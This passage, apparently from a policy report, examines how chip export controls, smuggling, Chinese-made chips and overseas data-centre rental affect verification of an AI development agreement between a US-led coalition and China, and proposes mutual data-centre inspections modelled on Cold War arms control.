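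A ban on new chip sales would be a weak penalty for a single violation, because a state that already had 29,000 chips could finish its 100-day run long before the ban hurt it. The threat would work better against a long series of violations, because AI chips usually last only a few years and the violator would need replacements. But a coalition that already refuses to sell China its best chips has little left to withhold. To use a cutoff as a penalty, it would have to start selling those chips, or at least promise to sell them if China complied.

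*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) acknowledges that cooperation might be unnecessary if strong chip controls and very good security around models preserved the American lead. In that case, nobody would need to inspect Chinese data centres. But this approach would not help with open-weight models that are already public, or with an accident at an American company.

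### How refusing to sell makes counting harder

Export controls have already made part of China's compute harder to trace. If a Chinese company bought Nvidia chips openly, the sale would appear in a distributor's accounts, but smugglers have a strong incentive to falsify those accounts, and about a third of China's compute now seems to have been smuggled in. Stricter enforcement could stop more chips at the border, but it wouldn't reveal where the chips already smuggled went.

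Chips made in China are the bigger long-term problem, because their sales records belong to Chinese companies. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, but a cheat would need only a small fraction of Nvidia's output. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship between 1.5 million and two million H100s in 2024, according to Baker and colleagues, and its sales have grown since. Even 2 percent of that would be 30,000 to 40,000 chips, enough for the secret run. Scher and colleagues likewise say the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

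Export controls have probably given Chinese companies more reason to buy from China's own chip industry, though they did not create that industry. The added incentive may help explain why these companies ordered so few of the H200s that Washington would license.

For the next two or three years, the coalition's control of chip supply probably helps verification more than it hurts, provided China agrees to inspections. Foreign suppliers' records still cover many of the chips in China, and Huawei can't quickly replace them. After that, the balance probably shifts as the chips that Chinese companies bought openly wear out. If smuggled and Chinese-made chips replace them, the coalition's records will cover a shrinking share of China's chips. This is a judgement about a trend, and a sudden improvement or failure at Huawei could change the dates by years.

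The coalition could keep its records useful for longer by selling chips on condition that it can check them. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how buyers use exported chips could replace some bans, which would also bring American companies more revenue. However, China could expel the inspectors and keep the chips. Renting out access to chips in other countries avoids much of that danger. If ByteDance trains a model in a Malaysian data centre, the operator can identify the customer, count the chips and switch them off. The American rule of November 2026 requires some overseas data centres to identify their users, which should help verification. But it also restricts renting, which gives Chinese companies a reason to move the work home, where outsiders can see less of it.

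### Checking the coalition's own members

China would also want to know whether the United States was cheating, and American and allied control of the chip supply does nothing to reassure it. If Epoch AI's regional shares are right, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. A secret run of 10²⁶ operations would take only about 0.2 percent of US compute, and the sales records that might reveal it belong to American companies and their suppliers.

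To check an AI agreement, Chinese inspectors would have to visit American data centres, as Soviet inspectors watched a missile plant in Utah under the INF Treaty. MIRI's draft agreement provides for this, and even lets them refuse permission for a training run. A coalition of democracies that only inspected its own members would give China no comparable assurance. American companies would worry about losing trade secrets, and both governments would worry about showing each other what to target, especially after Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger.

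During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists also worked together on inspection methods. In the Joint Verification Experiment, they tried out ways of measuring nuclear tests, which Bucknall and colleagues say helped later arms control agreements. China and the United States could do something similar for AI without relaxing any chip controls. Each could offer one ordinary data centre running a model that anyone can download, and the other's inspectors could try to work out what the chips were doing.
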